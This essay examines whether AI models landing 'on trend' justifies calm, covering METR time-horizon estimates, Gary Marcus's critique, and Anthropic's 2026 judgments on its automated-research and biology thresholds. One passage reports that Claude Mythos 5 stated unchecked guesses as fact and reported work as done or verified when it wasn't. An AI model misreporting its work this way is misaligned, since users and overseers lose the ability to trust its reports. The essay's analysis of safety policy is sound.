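In May 2026, METR's estimate that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours caused alarm on social media, although it was almost exactly what a 131-day doubling time implied. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued for calm in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He noted that the horizon covered only software tasks and was for 50% success, which is weak evidence of reliability. He wrote that much of the recent improvement probably came from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checks, which work best in programming and mathematics. He added that Mythos was close to trend on the ECI, a broader measure, and that very few things that grow exponentially do so for long.

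Marcus's first three points are about what AI can do today, and they are good objections to the claim that Mythos could do most jobs. He also guessed that Mythos would succeed on under 20% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and perhaps under 10%. Claude Fable 5, a somewhat stronger model released a month later, reached 15.8%, so he was very probably right about the 20%.

But the same points are much less reassuring about hacking, which is software work. An attacker loses little from failed attempts and may need only one success. A reader of Marcus's post similarly said of ordinary programming that a 50% success rate can transform work that a person checks, but is a disaster if the output goes straight to customers.

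Repeated attempts help less than one might expect, because failures tend to fall on the same tasks. GPT-5 always completed about a third of the tasks near its horizon, sometimes completed another third, and never completed the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each attempt at the middle group, five attempts would raise its overall success rate from 50% to about 66%, compared with 97% if it had a 50% chance on every task. The increase to 66% would still be a large gain for an attacker with many possible targets.

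The opposing view is that a release being on trend shouldn't reassure anyone worried about what future models could do, because the trend itself is so fast. With a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon grows almost sevenfold a year. If Mythos's 16-hour horizon was on trend in April 2026, the same trend reaches about 110 hours by April 2027.

Marcus can't take much comfort from the ECI trend if he also doubts that trends continue. If the trend is a good guide, it implies another 14 points of progress in the next year, and if it isn't, a model's position on it is weak evidence of what comes next. He could reply that he only meant that Mythos was no evidence of acceleration. That is fair, but it is a much weaker claim than the claim that AI is far from general intelligence.

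Marcus's comparison with the baby has a similar gap. We know roughly how much adults weigh, but not where the time horizon will level off. He mentions as possible limits shortages of energy and chips, and problems where answers are hard to check. The horizon can't double forever, but going from 16 hours to 2,000 takes only seven doublings, and growth has to slow within those seven to delay a milestone at that level. It hadn't slowed half a year later, when Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months.

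Still, the speed of the trend doesn't justify a sudden panic in May, because anyone who already knew about it had nearly the same reason to worry in March.

The forecaster Peter Wildeford feared instead that Mythos had "broken" METR's graph by solving nearly all of its tasks, so that the graph could no longer show the limits of AI. Marcus answered that the tasks still left plenty of room at 80% or 95% success. He was right that a higher standard makes an easy test more useful, but METR still needed harder tasks to measure the 50% horizon, whatever the expected date was. METR's November results came from a harder set.

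### Trend lines in Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, including one for automated AI research. The company meets that threshold if it has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if progress goes twice as fast as it would without much help from AI, and AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

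In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had done neither. Its main reason was that staff had used the model extensively and it didn't seem close to replacing them, rather than anything about the trend. In a sample of 886 everyday uses, the model stated an unchecked guess as fact 41 times and reported work as done or verified when it wasn't 16 times.

Anthropic used the trend to argue that progress hadn't doubled in speed. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 on the AECI, 2.4 points more than Mythos Preview had scored nine weeks earlier. That is a rate of 13.8 points a year, almost exactly the old slope. Anthropic reasoned that if AI were speeding up its own development with each generation, Mythos 5 should have been even further above the historical line than Mythos Preview was.

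This is a sensible use of a trend line, because the threshold is about the pace of progress. But two models released nine weeks apart provide only weak evidence about the slope. Doubling the slope would have raised the expected gain from 2.4 points to 4.7, while the 95% interval for each score extends roughly three to four points in either direction. If the two errors are independent, the result favours the old slope over the doubled one by only about 1.5 to 1. Someone who thought the two equally likely would move to 59% for the old slope. The errors may partly cancel because the two models took many of the same tests, and in that case the evidence is stronger.

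Anthropic called Mythos 5 on trend even though it was well above the line through the company's earlier models, because it fitted the same line "shifted up by the Mythos Preview capability jump." Shifting the line once is reasonable, but shifting it after every jump could hide an acceleration. Mythos Preview's jump was 5.8 points, and the usual pace is 13.6 points a year. Two such jumps a year would nearly double that pace, yet every model released between jumps could still match the latest shifted line.

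Anthropic had outside support from METR, which tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. But METR couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities from those tasks, so the results did little to rule out a larger advance.

In its August risk report, Anthropic still judged that it hadn't met the threshold, but it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, SiliconANGLE reported. According to Brinsa, Anthropic added in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", and METR thought it would have been more informative to describe the speed-up as roughly twofold rather than less than twofold.

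METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold, which METR describes as an early warning. That was only five weeks after the Mythos 5 system card. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not yet crossed it. Anthropic's June judgment may well have been correct, but a reader who saw only "on the expected trendline" couldn't have known that it would soon be a close call.

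#### The November decision

On 10 November, Anthropic wrote in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and on how fast it was progressing overall, not on evidence from its current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though this was uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, because one judgment is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

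The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic can "observe or expect". Benchmark scores lag behind research, so by the time several models show a faster trend, the company has already done the work that produced them and may be well into the next round. Anthropic admitted in the prospectus that it had identified a significant acceleration only after it happened.

In June, Anthropic expected progress to continue at roughly the old rate, and Mythos 5 matched that expectation, which was a reason for calm. By November, it expected AI to help double the rate, which was a reason to declare the threshold met. The two conclusions are consistent because the expected rates were different. If future models match the faster rate, they will also be on trend, but that won't be a reason for calm.

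Outsiders can't judge how good the new forecast is, because Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner notes that METR had to leave forecasts for future models out of its own assessment. A forecaster who had read METR's assessment five days earlier had little reason to change their date again. Cotra had already concluded from it that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

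The decision could still affect what Anthropic does. At this threshold, the company plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems. It also plans more ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment. But on 10 November it was still "evaluating the implications", and it has said it can't commit to acting alone on the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry.

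### When being on trend is a fair reason for calm

An on-trend result is reassuring if the worry was that progress had suddenly sped up, and if the test would probably have shown a speed-up. Mythos 5's score meets the first condition but the second only weakly. Results from several models over a year, compared with a fixed trend line, would be much more convincing. Anthropic's policy helps by measuring the doubling against progress without significant AI help. Without a fixed baseline, a speed-up that lasts long enough becomes part of the trend, and new models then look on-trend.

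An on-trend release can also reassure people who planned around the trend and are on schedule. A government that began its 18-month licensing scheme in time can treat the next on-trend model as confirmation that the deadline hasn't moved, while one that hasn't begun has less time left after each release.

If the worry is about what a model can do, though, whether it is on trend hardly matters. When progress is steady, the first model to cross any fixed level of danger will usually be on trend. Dismissing concerns about each model for that reason would mean never issuing a warning.

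Anthropic applied this logic to biology in the Mythos 5 system card. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, used the model to design a way to protect rice from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists did better than all three teams with experts in plant disease. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours.

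Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to create new biological weapons, mainly because the model was poor at original ideas and strategic judgment. It said this was much less clear than for earlier models, and judged the risk of catastrophe from such weapons to be low but higher than for any previous model. It therefore gave Fable 5, the version for general use, new filters that block advanced biology research. The filters depended on what the model could already do, so being on trend for AI research didn't count against them.
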